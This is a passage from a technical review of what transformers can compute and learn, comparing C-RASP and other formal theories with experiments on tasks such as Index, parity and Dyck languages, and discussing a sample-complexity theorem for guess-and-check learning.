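The sensitivity theory covers nine of the tasks and predicts difficulty only for Parity, so it does not predict the failures on Index-Parity, Index-All/Any and binary addition. Index-Parity depends on at most three bits of the string, and transformers learned a similar task when the positions of those bits were fixed. They failed when the question specified the positions, which could be anywhere in the string.

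C-RASP's failures are easier to explain. A C-RASP program can pass information along the string only by counting earlier positions with some property, and these counts don't depend on the later question. Suppose a program makes s counts and reads n bits before a question about one of them. Each count has at most n + 1 possible values, so the program can distinguish at most (n + 1)ˢ strings. It needs to distinguish all 2ⁿ, since any two different strings give different answers to some question. This takes at least 32 counts for 255 bits, and the number grows with n, so no fixed program can solve Index. An attention head avoids this problem because the positions it attends to can depend on the question. Altabaa and colleagues prove that one softmax head of width proportional to m can look up a key among 2ᵐ, while a C-RASP program for the same task must be exponentially large.

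This weakness casts doubt on many of C-RASP's successes too. It correctly predicted that ten tasks would be hard for transformers trained and tested at the same length, but the reasons often don't fit:

- Five of the predictions (Index-All/Any, Index-Parity, 2-hop, 3-hop and edge existence) follow from its inability to look things up. Transformers learned Index and 1-hop induction, so they don't share this inability.
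- For parity, the cause of the failure lies in training.
- On binary addition, accuracy kept improving with more training data and varied widely between seeds, which also suggests a problem of learning.

A limit on expressivity remains a plausible explanation for failure only on unbounded Dyck-2 and the two reachability tasks. For reachability, the predictions depend on unproved conjectures, and the transformers failed at eight points, a size at which the theoretical limits don't apply.

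Altabaa and colleagues attribute the success on 1-hop induction to content-dependent attention, which C-RASP lacks. Positional encodings probably matter too. Yang and Chiang had earlier proved that for every masked softmax transformer with fixed precision and no positional encoding, there is a C-RASP program that imitates it. No C-RASP program of any size solves 1-hop induction, so no such transformer can solve it at every length. The models that learned the task had positional encodings that the basic version of C-RASP leaves out.

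Edge existence shows how much the training signal can matter. In the main experiment, the transformer received feedback only on its final answer and failed to learn the task. Altabaa and colleagues then added feedback on whether each arrow in the list was the one in question. With this change, the transformer solved every size except 128, where the best seed reached 87%, and one configuration succeeded on inputs up to size 256 after training on sizes up to 32. The new version also put the question before the list instead of after it, so the model could compare each arrow with the question while processing the list. Part of the improvement may come from this new order.

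The star-free, AC0 and BAPO analyses all assume hard attention, and they underestimate transformers on majority. They predict that the task is hard, but small transformers learned it and stayed correct at eight times the training length. Softmax attention can average over the whole input, which hard attention can't.

### Pretrained models with and without reasoning

Without reasoning, the pretrained models solved only All/Any and edge existence at size 128. The far smaller transformers had learned majority and Index from examples, but not edge existence. The comparison isn't equal, since the small models had up to 65,536 examples of one task and the pretrained ones had three. But it shows that a theory of the architecture alone can't predict what a pretrained model will do. Altabaa and colleagues mention how text is divided into tokens, the training data and the interaction between many tasks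 as further influences.

With reasoning turned on at medium effort, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks, including parity, at every size up to 128. The exceptions were the Dyck tasks, binary addition and the version of Index-All with three named positions. This agrees with the results on chain of thought in the previous section, because a model that writes intermediate steps isn't bound by the limits on a single forward pass.

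Some of the remaining failures may have little to do with the tasks themselves. The Dyck questions required the complete set of permitted brackets after every position, and Altabaa and colleagues think this format caused the errors. Depending on how the prompt presented the numbers, 3% to 25% of the binary addition answers ran out of tokens and counted as wrong. Leaving these out would raise accuracy at middle sizes by up to 58 percentage points but would not change any grade. The test used GPT-5 from August 2025, and the newest of the five models dates from March 2026.

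### From a construction to a number of examples

Constructing a network by hand doesn't show that training will find it. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that connects construction and training for functions that have a C-RASP program. The theorem gives a number of training examples that is enough for low error on new examples from the same source.

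The learner in the theorem, called guess-and-check, draws all the weights of a transformer at random, tests the result on the training examples, and repeats this until every answer is right. Each weight can take only Q values, so every function the transformer can represent has some chance of coming up.

The proof estimates this chance using a small transformer, the teacher, that carries out the C-RASP program. A larger transformer, the student, computes the same function if part of it copies the teacher's weights and certain other weights are 0, so that the rest of the student can't interfere. If this fixes M weights and the others can have any value, a random draw gets all M right with probability Q^(−M).

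A bad set of weights, with an error above ε on new examples, gets all N training examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−εN). When N is somewhat larger than (M log Q)/ε, this probability is much smaller than Q^(−M), so a guess that passes the check is far more likely to be good than bad. For a student with L layers of width d and a fixed program, M grows in proportion to L·d, while the total number of weights grows in proportion to L·d².

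Rizvi-Martel and colleagues apply this to Dyck-1, using a C-RASP program with 7 operations and 9 variables. The program counts opening and closing brackets and checks that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals match at the end. They don't calculate how many examples are enough, but their formula gives about 10 million for a student with 7 layers of width 256 and 8-bit weights, a teacher of width 20 and a permitted error of 10%. In this case, M is 185,820. A bound based on all the weights would be more than ten times as large.

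This number is over 150 times the largest training set that Altabaa and colleagues used, but it is an upper bound, so many fewer examples may be enough. The number of guesses is a more serious problem, because a random draw copies the teacher with probability 256^(−185,820) and the theorem doesn't limit how long the learner can keep guessing. The theorem therefore bounds the data needed for learning but not the computation, whereas the failures on parity and edge existence occurred with plenty of data and a limited number of training steps.

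The theorem covers students with one attention head per layer and assumes that a teacher with Q-valued weights exists. It also requires training and test examples to come from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee for inputs longer than those in training. The paper contains no experiments and leaves open whether gradient descent behaves like guess-and-check. Parity falls outside the theorem because it has no C-RASP program. Even if the theorem did cover parity, a bound of this kind could not explain why parity is hard, because it shows how many examples are enough, not that fewer would fail.
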